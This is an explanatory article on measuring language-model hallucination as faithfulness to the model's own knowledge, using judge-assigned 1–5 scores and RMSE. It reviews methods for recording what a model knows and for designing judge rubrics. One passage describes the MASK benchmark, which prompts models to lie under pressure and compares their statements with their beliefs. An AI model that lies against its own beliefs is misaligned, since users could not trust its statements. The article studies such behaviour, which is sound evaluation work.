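# Measuring hallucination and faithfulness in language model outputs with judge-assigned ordinal scores and root mean square error

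## What the metric is and what it is meant to measure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. They sometimes state things that have no basis, as fluently as everything else they write, and researchers call these statements hallucinations. Depending on the definition, a hallucination may contradict a document the user supplied, the facts of the world, or the answer the same model gives when asked plainly. One way to measure hallucination is to check whether a model's answer contradicts the model's own knowledge. A second language model rates how well the two match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the evaluator combines the ratings from many questions into one number, the root mean square error (RMSE).

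The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator puts a question to the model and gives it no document, search engine or other help. The reply is the answer under test.
2. The evaluator establishes what the model knows about the matter, for instance by asking the bare question many times and taking the answer that keeps coming back.
3. A second model, the judge, receives the answer together with the record of what the first model knows. Its instructions, the rubric, describe what each score means. The judge returns a 5 for full agreement, a 1 for none, or something in between.
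4. The evaluator summarises the scores as an RMSE, a kind of average error in which large misses weigh more heavily than small ones.

What a model knows is usually called its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its trained weights alone, including things it has wrong. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Knowledge faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the model's parametric knowledge.

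The answer and the knowledge both come from the same model, so the recipe in effect checks one part of the model's output against another. The two can differ because the wording around a question affects the reply. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Asked for the national animal of Greenland, the model correctly answered "polar bear" under a neutral prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" under a prompt that called for factual and precise answers.

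The judge's ratings are ordinal scores. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps may not be the same size. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a judge, which rates answers on a scale from factual objectivity to explicit censorship, with a verbal description for each level. The study treats the ratings as ordinal data rather than interval data, which would have equal spacing between levels. The fourth step of the recipe, however, assumes equal spacing because computing an RMSE involves subtracting scores from one another.

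### What "hallucination" can mean

In summarising and translation, a hallucination is anything in the output that the source text does not support. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) defines faithfulness as factual consistency with a supplied source and treats it as the opposite of hallucination. In one of its examples, from a travel company's customer service, the correct summary of a booking gives the total charge as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. A corrupted version gives 899.50, which contradicts the source. Another keeps the correct total but adds that it is roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. That sentence is unfaithful because the source does not support the remark about the phone, though the remark may well be true. Source faithfulness is agreement with a document supplied along with the question. Judges often score it from 1 to 5, as they do in *Do LLMs Make More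 Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), where the source is a set of structured facts that the model has to put into sentences.

Other researchers use "hallucination" to mean a conflict with facts about the world. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels an answer a factual hallucination if it contradicts verified sources and the model presents it as fact. It counts a wrong answer expressed with doubt, or an "I don't know", as an error but not a hallucination. By contrast, a plain factual error rate is the share of answers or claims that are false when checked against the world, however tentative the wording. Readers therefore need to know the counting rule to interpret a hallucination rate.

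Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination and factuality are separate problems and need separate benchmarks. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its current input. Factuality is correctness according to some authority outside the model, which can be hard to choose because facts change and experts disagree. The two problems also need different remedies, since declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but does not improve its factual knowledge. Under their definition, a false answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination. They class TruthfulQA, a popular test built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality because the errors it detects are falsehoods that models learned from human writing.

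*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also adopts the separation, which it credits to a 2024 article by Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues. But the separation is far from universal. Simhi and colleagues, for example, define hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs.

Knowledge faithfulness is close to, but not identical to, the *HalluLens* definition. Bang and colleagues compare answers with the training data, using Wikipedia as a proxy because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. A model can train on a Wikipedia page and still be unable to state what was on it. If it then guesses wrong, *HalluLens* counts the answer as a hallucination. In the four-step recipe, the guess doesn't contradict anything the model knows, so before the judge scores anything, the evaluator needs a rule for such cases, such as leaving them out of the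 average.

The word "faithfulness" can also mislead. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes faithfulness as alignment with the ground truth or the source material, and notes that a universal definition is hard to give. Someone who sees an unexplained "faithfulness score" will probably assume that it compares the output with one of those two. Agreement with the model's own knowledge is a less common meaning, so an evaluator who reports it should say so explicitly.

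### One answer through the recipe

Suppose the question is in which year the first Tay Bridge, in Scotland, collapsed. The correct answer is 1879. The bridge had opened in 1878, so 1878 is an easy mistake. Four combinations of knowledge and answer are possible, and a judge that does its job would score them like this:

| Year the model gives consistently when asked plainly | Year in the answer under test | Score for knowledge faithfulness | Is the answer true? |
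|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 1879 | 5 | Yes |
| 1878 | 1878 | 5 | No |
| 1879 | 1878 | 1 | No |
| 1878 | 1879 | 1 | Yes |

The metric gives full marks to a model that has learned the wrong date and gives it consistently, including in the test, because the answer is faithful to the model's knowledge even though it is factually wrong. A model that has learned the right date but states a different one is unfaithful. If both models answer "1878", a user checking the date in an encyclopedia will find the same error in each. Only the second step of the recipe, which establishes each model's knowledge, distinguishes the two cases.

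In the bottom row, which is odder, a model that has the wrong date happens to give the right one, and the judge marks it down for a true answer. This follows from the definition, since the score measures agreement rather than truth. It should be rarer than the other mismatch, because many more slips lead to a false answer than to a true one.

When the answer is a single date, the judge has little use for the scores between 1 and 5. They are more useful for longer answers. A paragraph on the disaster might give the same year that the model gives when asked directly but name a different engineer, in which case a 3 or a 4 is reasonable. The choice between them depends on the rubric.

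If the evaluator supplies an encyclopedia entry with the correct year and a model that has always given 1878 still answers "1878", the answer is faithful to the model's own knowledge but not to the source. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a test set around this conflict. It asks a model each question repeatedly without documents, takes the majority answer as the model's "dominant belief", and selects the questions where that belief contradicts accurate evidence. The paper aims to make models follow the evidence, so it counts an answer that sticks to the model's own knowledge as a failure. In such cases, a higher score for knowledge faithfulness would be undesirable. The first step of the recipe avoids the conflict by withholding documents.

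### Why anyone would want this number

People who use a language model mostly care whether its answers are true. Developers who build the model or products that use it also need to know why an answer is false, because the fix depends on the cause. If the model lacks the fact, they have to supply it or get the model to abstain, but if the model has the fact and fails to report it, giving it more documents may not help.

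Simhi and colleagues tested this on three small open models. They classed a question as known if a model answered it correctly on every neutral attempt, and as unknown if it never did. They then used altered prompts to draw out wrong answers to the known questions, and tried to correct both kinds of error by adding an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt, but never more than 3.2% of the errors on unknown ones. Some of that gap comes from the sorting, since a question counted as unknown only if the model had already failed it on every try, but a better prompt still cannot retrieve information that the model lacks.

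Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, similarly distinguish facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot recall. A model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer when asked which famous band first played there. An accuracy score treats this failure the same as knowing nothing about the band. They suggest larger models and broader training data to address missing facts. To address failures of recall, they suggest letting the model reason before it answers, and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model uses what it has learned.

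Both of these studies count a model as knowing a fact only if it can produce the correct answer. Under either definition, the model that is sure of 1878 would not know the fact, whereas the four-step recipe gives it a 5. A high score for knowledge faithfulness can therefore reflect either correct knowledge or a firmly held mistake, so an evaluator choosing a remedy also needs a factual error rate. If answers are often false, the problem lies in what the model knows when they are faithful, and somewhere between that knowledge and the answer when they are not.

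A second motive is to separate honesty from knowledge. Tests of truthfulness reward a model for knowing more, so a more capable model can look more honest when it is only better informed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and describes the published method closest to the recipe. The benchmark asks a model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the paper calls the model's belief. It also puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement. It measures honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

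*The MASK Benchmark* differs from the recipe in two ways. First, its judge only extracts what each text asserts (for example, that a figure is above 5%), and a program compares the statement with the belief. Ren and colleagues considered asking a judge to make that comparison directly but found this unreliable and hard to interpret. Second, they reserve the word "lie" for a statement that departs from the model's belief and is meant to be taken as true, and they distinguish lies from hallucinations. The recipe cannot make that distinction, because a score of 1 shows that the answer departed from the model's knowledge but could equally reflect a slip, a confusing prompt or a deliberate falsehood.

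### A recipe with an ambiguous last step

This metric is not a standard benchmark, because it has no official set of questions, agreed rubric or designated judge. Repeated questioning without documents, judges with five-point rubrics and RMSE are all common, but evaluators can combine them in many ways. Two teams can therefore both follow the four steps and get scores that are not comparable.

The term RMSE is also ambiguous. RMSE measures how far a set of scores lies from a reference, and judge scores have two possible references. One is the top of the scale. If every answer scored a 5, the RMSE from the top score would be zero, and it grows as answers fall short. This version describes the model under test and is the one the recipe calls for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar measure, the distance of each answer from perfect agreement with an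 expert's reference, but it uses human raters instead of a judge and an ordinary average instead of RMSE.

The other reference is a set of human ratings of the same answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses RMSE this way to measure how closely various arrangements of judge models reproduce human scores. A low value means that the judge rates much as people do, whether or not the answers are good. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have an RMSE of zero from the top score, but its RMSE against human scores would be large if human raters had found half of those answers poor.

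## Finding out what the model knows

The judge compares an answer with what the rated model knows, so the evaluator has to supply a record of that knowledge. Evaluators can't read this record directly from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers with no index of facts. They have to infer it from the answers the model repeats when asked again, its answers to reworded questions, the confidence it reports, or its internal activity as it runs. These methods can give different results for the same fact, so the choice of method affects the score.

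### Repeating the question

The simplest method is closed-book questioning, which means asking the model the same question many times without documents and keeping the most frequent answer. The answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Huang and colleagues, who used this method to find conflicts between a model's closed-book answers and the evidence, discarded any question whose most frequent answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts. With five attempts, for example, an answer has to appear at least three times.

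If five attempts at the Tay Bridge question produce 1879 four times and 1878 once, an evaluator who requires three or four matching answers records 1879 as the model's knowledge. An evaluator who requires five matching answers has nothing to record and leaves the question out. If the answer under test was 1878, the judge gives it a 1 under the looser rule, but the stricter rule keeps the mismatch out of the average.

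Five attempts are also a small sample, so the label depends partly on luck. The table below shows the chances for two imaginary models. One answers 1879 on 80% of attempts and 1878 on the rest. The other gives each year on half of its attempts.

| Matching answers required | Label for the five answers above | Chance that the 80% model gets the label "knows 1879" | Chance that the evenly split model gets a "known" label for either year |
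|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Known | 94% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | Known | 74% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | Not known | 33% | 6% |

A threshold of three always credits the evenly split model with a belief, because one of its two answers must appear in at least three of the five attempts. A threshold of five usually avoids that mistake, but it rejects the 80% model two times out of three. More attempts reduce the problem. With 25 attempts, a threshold of 18 credits the 80% model with a belief 89% of the time and the evenly split model 4% of the time.

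A strict threshold also tends to make the rated model look better than it is. It removes the questions the model answers inconsistently, where a test answer is most likely to differ from the usual answer. Evaluators should therefore report the threshold and how many questions it removed.

Published rules for deciding whether a model knows an answer differ widely. Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question, one with the randomness switched off and five at a moderate temperature. They labelled the question "known" if all six were correct and "unknown" if none were. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also collected six answers for *FAITH*, a method for training models to be more factual, but they counted a question as known if at least one answer was correct. Suppose the correct date is 1879, and a model answers 1879 once and 1878 five times. Under Dong's rule the model knows the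 date, under Simhi's the question gets neither label, and under Huang's the model believes the date is 1878.

Of these, only Huang's rule fits the recipe as it stands, because the other two count only correct answers as knowledge.

The choice of threshold might matter little if models rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. In *HACK*, a follow-up to the earlier work, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted how often three small open models did this when they answered each question six times. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the models were right all six times on about two thirds of the questions and never right on about 30%, which left under 4% with mixed results. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, about 5% were mixed. These low figures are reassuring, but they don't show whether the wrong answers to a question matched. A model that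 was never right could have repeated one wrong answer because it held a false belief, or given six different ones because it was guessing.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues used four kinds of altered prompt to draw out errors on questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. The mildest added a request for factual answers. One imitated a chatty user, and another told a story, with typing errors, about two students who only needed to pass a test. The harshest put three questions with false answers before the real one.

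The models got between 4% and 24% of these known questions wrong, with the highest rates under the harshest prompt. The prompt that asked for factual answers still produced errors on 4% to 5% of known questions from TriviaQA and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. Some of these errors may be random variation, since a model that answers a question correctly on 90% of attempts has a better than even chance of getting it right six times in a row.

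The *HACK* study used steering to test whether the "known" and "unknown" labels reflect a real difference inside the model. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it answers. The researchers computed this adjustment from the difference between the model's average activity on correct answers and on hallucinated ones. Steering gives the model no documents, so it should help mainly when the model already knows the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The labels therefore do reflect a real difference, though the corrections in the unknown group suggest that a model can fail six times on a question whose answer it knows.

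Simhi and colleagues also sorted errors by how certain the model was. They were most concerned about high-certainty errors on questions the model can answer correctly, which they call certainty misalignment. They put its frequency at 9% to 43%, and found it both in base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and in models tuned to follow instructions. Because a confident answer can still contradict the answer the model usually gives, an evaluator using the recipe cannot skip the repeated questions and treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

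### Rewording and reversing the question

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows only whether its answer is stable under that wording. Calderon and colleagues used a stricter test on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote four questions about each fact, two for each half. For the fact linking Oasis and the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask for the band and two for the club. The model answered each question eight times. They counted it as knowing a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions were correct.

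The researchers separately tested whether the model had stored the fact. They gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were correct.

The strongest of the 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, against 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

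An evaluator has to decide which of these counts as the model's knowledge. Suppose a model completes the Wikipedia passage with 1879 but answers 1878 whenever someone asks for the date. The answer 1878 is unfaithful if the record comes from the passage, but faithful if it comes from plain questions. Plain questions are the more natural choice for this recipe, because the answer under test is also a reply to a question. But a high score then doesn't show that the model has used everything it stored.

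Reversing a question affected recall more than rewording it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when questions followed the order of the source text, and 74% when they reversed it. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions worded like the source and more natural versions, and found no significant effect. This result may be compatible with the errors that altered prompts produced in the earlier experiments, because Simhi's prompts changed the material around the question rather than the question itself. Calderon's comparisons also measured overall performance, which can stay level while some facts become easier to recall and others harder.

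When the strongest models reasoned before answering, which the paper calls thinking, their recall failures fell from 26–34% to 11–12%. The evaluator should therefore use the same thinking setting for the record and the answer under test. Otherwise, an error about a fact that the model can recall only with thinking will look like a failure of faithfulness.

### Stated confidence and internal activity

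Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation than questioning it repeatedly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models for probabilities and for scores on several scales, but the results were poor. They had more success showing the model a candidate answer, asking whether it was correct, and reading off the probability that the model assigned to the word "True". This method can only assess a proposed answer, so it can supplement repeated questioning but not replace it.

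In their main experiment, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They then sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score.

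One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The researchers compared two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four incorrect ones, in eight pairs. Ranking by the model's probability of producing each answer put the correct answer first in three pairs, for a knowledge score of 0.375, while the probe did so in all eight.

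Across the three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

That does not make probes a better source for the record. This probe was trained on examples labelled true or false, so it picks out correct answers, but the recipe also needs the mistakes the model makes consistently. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. And if parametric knowledge means what a model can state, an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts hardly counts. In the Volvo case, closed-book questioning would put "BMW" in the record, and the judge should give that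 answer a 5.

### Two attempts to train on the model's own knowledge

Developers have also used estimates of a model's knowledge to train it. They do this because fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can require it to state facts it never learned, which may teach it to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried removing such facts from the examples.

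They split each example answer into separate claims, and a second model wrote five questions about each claim that depended on factual knowledge. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. This rule is lenient, because a claim can pass with two supporting answers and four contradicting ones out of ten if the contradictions come from only two questions. The model knew 79.4% of the claims by this test. The second model then rewrote the examples without the claims that failed.

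After the model was trained on the rewritten examples, 56.2% of the claims in its biographies had support in Wikipedia, up from 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies requested, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

In a further experiment, the training examples differed only in their proportion of known claims and, somewhat, in their length. The share of claims in the biographies that had support was 39.1% when none of the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. So training entirely on known claims helped, but going from none to half made almost no difference.

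Becker and colleagues also tested an older method that replaces the example answers with the base model's own output, on the assumption that a model mostly writes what it knows. The method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which gives evaluators reason to be cautious about using a single closed-book answer as their record of a model's knowledge.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, estimated knowledge from long answers instead. Their method, KLCF, samples eight responses to each question from the base model, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and uses the rest as a checklist. A claim can make the checklist even if it appears in only one of the eight responses. Training rewards the model for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and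 for making claims that a separate scoring model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, rates as likely to be true.

KLCF raised the share of supported claims on FActScore, a test based on biographies, from 46.8% to 61.2% for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On LongFact, which tests long answers on many topics, a measure of how many relevant facts the model covered rose from 0.614 to 0.776. Both parts of the reward were necessary. With only the reward for likely truth, the FActScore result was even higher, at 69.6%, but coverage on a third test fell from 0.661 to 0.369 because the model left out so much.

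These studies offer evaluators two ways to assess long answers. Becker's method checks whether the model can recall each claim in a text. Li's method lists what the model can state and checks the answer for each item, so it also detects omissions. Evaluators would have to drop Li's Wikipedia check, however, because it removes the model's false beliefs from the list. Neither study shows that the trained models became more faithful to their own knowledge, because both measured success by support from outside sources.

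### Comparing wording with consistency

All of the "known" labels above depend on a cutoff, so an answer that the model gives 80% of the time may count as known or unknown depending on where the cutoff is set. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a score that needs no cutoff and compares how decisively an answer states each claim with how consistently the model makes that claim. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the formulas.

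The evaluator first asks the question another *k* times, which produces the answers *A*₁ to *A*ₖ. The model's confidence in a claim *A* is the share of those answers that do not contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ answers that do not contradict } A}{k}$$

The claim's decisiveness, dec(*A*), is the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true, going only by how the response words it. A judge model estimates this number. For a response *R* with *n* claims, the score is one minus the average gap:

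$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \in R} \left|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\right|$$

The table applies this to the five Tay Bridge answers, four of which were 1879, using plausible values for decisiveness. The last column gives the rating a judge should assign if its record of the model's knowledge is "1879".

| Answer under test | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithful-uncertainty score | Judge's rating |
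|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It collapsed in 1879." | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| "It collapsed in 1878." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "Possibly 1878, but I'm not sure." | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 or 2 |

If the second answer also named the engineer, Thomas Bouch, just as flatly, and all five samples gave the same name, that claim would have a gap of zero. The average gap would then be 0.4 and the score 0.6.

The third row shows the main difference between the two measures. The judge rates whether an answer agrees with what the model usually states, while the formula measures whether the answer's wording matches the model's confidence. A hedged answer that departs from what the model usually states therefore scores badly with the judge but well on the formula, because the model has low confidence in it. Neither measures truth, since a model that always answers 1878 without hedging gets full marks on both,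 even if 1878 is wrong.

The formula also makes it easier to find out why a score is low, because an evaluator can check the contradictions and the decisiveness estimates separately, whereas a judge's single rating combines everything. But the formula requires fresh samples for every question and a contradiction check for every claim, and it still depends on a judge to assess the wording.

A plain average of this score can also mislead, because a model that is consistent on most questions can score well by sounding certain about everything. Yona and colleagues therefore group answers by confidence and give every level equal weight. A model that states everything flatly then scores 0.5. Current models score between 0.5 and 0.7, which Yona and colleagues interpret as only a weak link between wording and confidence. A model that presented every answer as a coin toss would score 0.75 by the same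 arithmetic, so they are not quite right to describe 0.5 as the score for any wording that ignores confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025), which applies the measure to a range of models, also reports a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which gives no credit for uniform hedging.

### When the judge has no record

The most common flaw in this kind of evaluation is leaving out the record. The evaluator shows the judge a question and an answer, and asks how faithful the answer is to the model's knowledge. The judge has no access to what the model knows, so it can only compare the answer with its own knowledge.

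Suppose the rated model always dates the collapse to 1878 and the judge has learned the correct date, 1879. The model's answer should get a 5 for knowledge faithfulness, but the judge gives it a 1. If the model usually answers 1878 but answers 1879 in the test, the judge gives it a 5 when it should get a 1. In effect, the judge is estimating factual accuracy. If the judge has also learned the wrong date, its ratings don't measure accuracy either. Changing the judge can therefore change the score even if the rated model stays the same.

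Even models of similar size know different things. In the *HACK* study, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair knew, both knew about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. Making the rated model its own judge does not solve the problem, because it would still have no record to work from and might favour its own answers.

The evaluator can remedy this by including the record in the judge's instructions, with the counts (for example, "1878 in five of five attempts"), and telling the judge to use it as the reference even where it is false. This may not be enough, since the conflicts that Huang and colleagues collected show that models sometimes rely on their own knowledge when the text they are given contradicts it. The evaluator can test for this by planting cases where the record and the answer contain the same mistake. A judge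 that follows its instructions will give those answers a 5.

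## How the judge turns an answer into a score

Once the evaluator has a record of the model's knowledge, the judge can compare the answer with it. For knowledge faithfulness, the judge's prompt contains the question, the record, the answer under test, the rubric and the required reply format.

### What the judge reads

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) includes two typical judge prompts from tests of systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. In one, the judge receives a passage, a question and an answer, and rates its confidence that the answer is good and accurate on a five-level scale from no confidence to extreme confidence. None of the levels mentions the passage, so a judge could follow the instructions exactly and still rely on its own knowledge.

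Sardana adapted the other prompt for Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade text. The judge rates how accurately the response reflects the evidence in the reference passage, but each score level combines several faults. A 3 covers minor unsupported details, imprecise terminology, missing limitations and an uneven level of detail, so two answers can both get a 3 with no fault in common.

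The reference makes a large difference to the judge's accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference answer supported another answer to a TruthfulQA question. With the reference in the prompt, the judges were right 93% to 98% of the time. In a smaller test on 40 answers, removing the reference cut their accuracy to between 55% and 75%. Half of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%.

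Evaluators should also keep earlier scores out of the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests what happens when a system revises an answer and an earlier score stays in the judge's prompt. These scores were random, so they carried no information about the answer, and an independent judge would have given the same average with or without them. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence. The simplest precaution is to score every answer in a fresh conversation.

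### A rubric that covers "I don't know"

Neither of Sardana's prompts specifies a score for "I don't know". A judge using the first prompt could give that reply a 1 because it doesn't address the question, while a judge using the second might score it highly because it avoids speculation. Without a specified score, each judge will rate the reply differently, and the scores of models that often decline to answer will depend mostly on the judge.

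For knowledge faithfulness, the right score also depends on the record. The response "I don't know" withholds knowledge if the model otherwise answers the question consistently, but it correctly describes the model's knowledge if there is no consistent answer. The example rubric below therefore has a column for each case.

| Score | The record contains a consistent answer | The record contains no consistent answer |
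|---|---|---|
| 5 | The main answer matches the record, and no detail contradicts it. | The response says that it does not know, or offers a guess and clearly labels it as one. |
| 4 | The main answer matches, but a minor detail contradicts the record. | Not used |
| 3 | The main answer matches, but an important detail contradicts the record; or the response says that it does not know. | The response gives an answer with some doubt. |
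| 2 | The main answer contradicts the record, but the response expresses doubt. | Not used |
| 1 | The main answer contradicts the record, and the response states it as fact. | The response states an answer as fact. |

The judge also needs some general instructions:

- Treat the record as correct, even where you believe it is false.
- The main answer is the fact that the question asks for.
- Ignore details that the record does not cover.
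- Do not lower the score because the response leaves out details.

The third instruction reflects a difference from source faithfulness. A remark that isn't in the record may still be something the model knows, because the record covers only what the evaluator asked about. The evaluator has to question the model about such details before scoring them.

Giving a 3 to "I don't know" when the model does know is a compromise. A 1 would score it the same as a flat contradiction, which favours models that guess, while a 5 would give a perfect score to a model that refused every question. Since any value is partly arbitrary, the evaluator should also report how often the model declined to answer.

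The right-hand column slightly widens the meaning of knowledge faithfulness, because a confident guess gets a 1 even though it contradicts nothing in the record. An evaluator who instead excludes such guesses from the average must also exclude "I don't know" replies to the same kind of question. Otherwise, each admission of ignorance would add a 5 to the model's average, but guesses would not lower it.

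### Whole answers or separate claims

A judge can rate an answer as a whole or split it into claims and check each one. Zhang compared these approaches using three labels: supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. On TruthfulQA, the faulty answers were misconceptions that contradicted the reference. On ASQA, which has ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, which has questions with long lists of answers, the faulty answers left out half of the reference. Zhang also tried splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered each one. The table gives the range of accuracy across three or four judges.

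| What the judge splits into claims | TruthfulQA (contradictions) | ASQA (omissions) | QAMPARI (omissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it rates the whole answer | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| The answer | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| The reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |

Splitting the answer into claims works about as well as rating it whole, or slightly better, when the fault is a contradiction. It works worse when the fault is an omission, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference.

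The best method therefore depends on whether omissions count as faults. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and counted nine incomplete ones as fully supported. Splitting the answer matched these labels best for all three judges, though only by one or two answers, and splitting the reference matched them worst.

Under the example rubric, an omission is a fault only if the response fails to give the main answer. An answer that gives the year of the Tay Bridge disaster but not the engineer contradicts nothing in the record. Splitting a long answer into claims is therefore reasonable, and it also shows which claim lowered the score. But the evaluator still has to turn the list of claims into a number, and using the share that match the record would weight a wrong year and a wrong middle name equally. One solution is to have the judge list the claims and then apply the rubric to the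 whole answer.

Judges may penalise omissions without being asked to. When Jing and colleagues cut correct summaries into single sentences, GPT-4 gave 6.8% of the 1,393 sentences the lowest score, mainly because each one left out so much. The example instructions therefore tell the judge not to penalise omissions.

### Reasoning first, or the score first

Many prompts include a request for the judge to explain its score. Language models write from beginning to end, so the explanation can influence the score only if it comes first.

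In Jing and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 was more sensitive to hallucination when it explained before scoring. When every sentence of a summary contained an unsupported addition, GPT-4 gave an average score of 1.29 with an explanation and 2.16 without one. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini was about equally sensitive to contradictions with or without an explanation.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different task. Its judge, the open model OLMo2-32B, rated short continuations of text from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed better with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. Giving the score first also cut the output from about 150 tokens (word fragments) to 10. The evaluator can choose between the two orders by testing both on a sample of answers with human ratings.

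Explanations also help people check the judge. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents the RULERS method, which fixes the interpretation of each criterion in advance, ties every judgement to evidence in the text and aligns the scores with the human scale. In most tests, its scores agreed with human ratings better than those of other methods, and they changed less when the researchers reworded the rubric or reordered its criteria. A judge of knowledge faithfulness could similarly quote the line of the record that supports its score.

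### Reading out the number

The evaluator usually takes the score from the judge's written reply, which can cause problems. Some of the smaller models that Jing and colleagues tested added text around the required format, so a program couldn't always read the result. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded student essays, and some of the scores weren't on the scale, such as 100 where only multiples of 40 were allowed. A rule set in advance rounded these to the nearest permitted score, with ties rounded down, so 100 became 80. Evaluators need a rule like this before they see the results.

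The alternative is to read the judge's probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the digits 1 to 5. The evaluator can multiply each score *r* by its probability *P*(*r*) and add up the results:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.55 to a 5, 0.35 to a 4 and 0.10 to a 3. The most likely score is 5, but the expected score is 4.45. If the judge instead gives 0.55 to a 5 and 0.45 to a 1, the most likely score is still 5, but the expected score is 3.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the expected score because the most likely score hides whether the judge put nearly all its probability on one score or split it between several.

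The expected score may also be more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 cases from two benchmarks of judge quality, and the expected score did better in 92. The paper also found that when the judge reasons before scoring, the probability tends to concentrate on one score, which leaves little difference between the methods. Without reasoning, the probability was more spread out and the results were often better, especially for the expected score.

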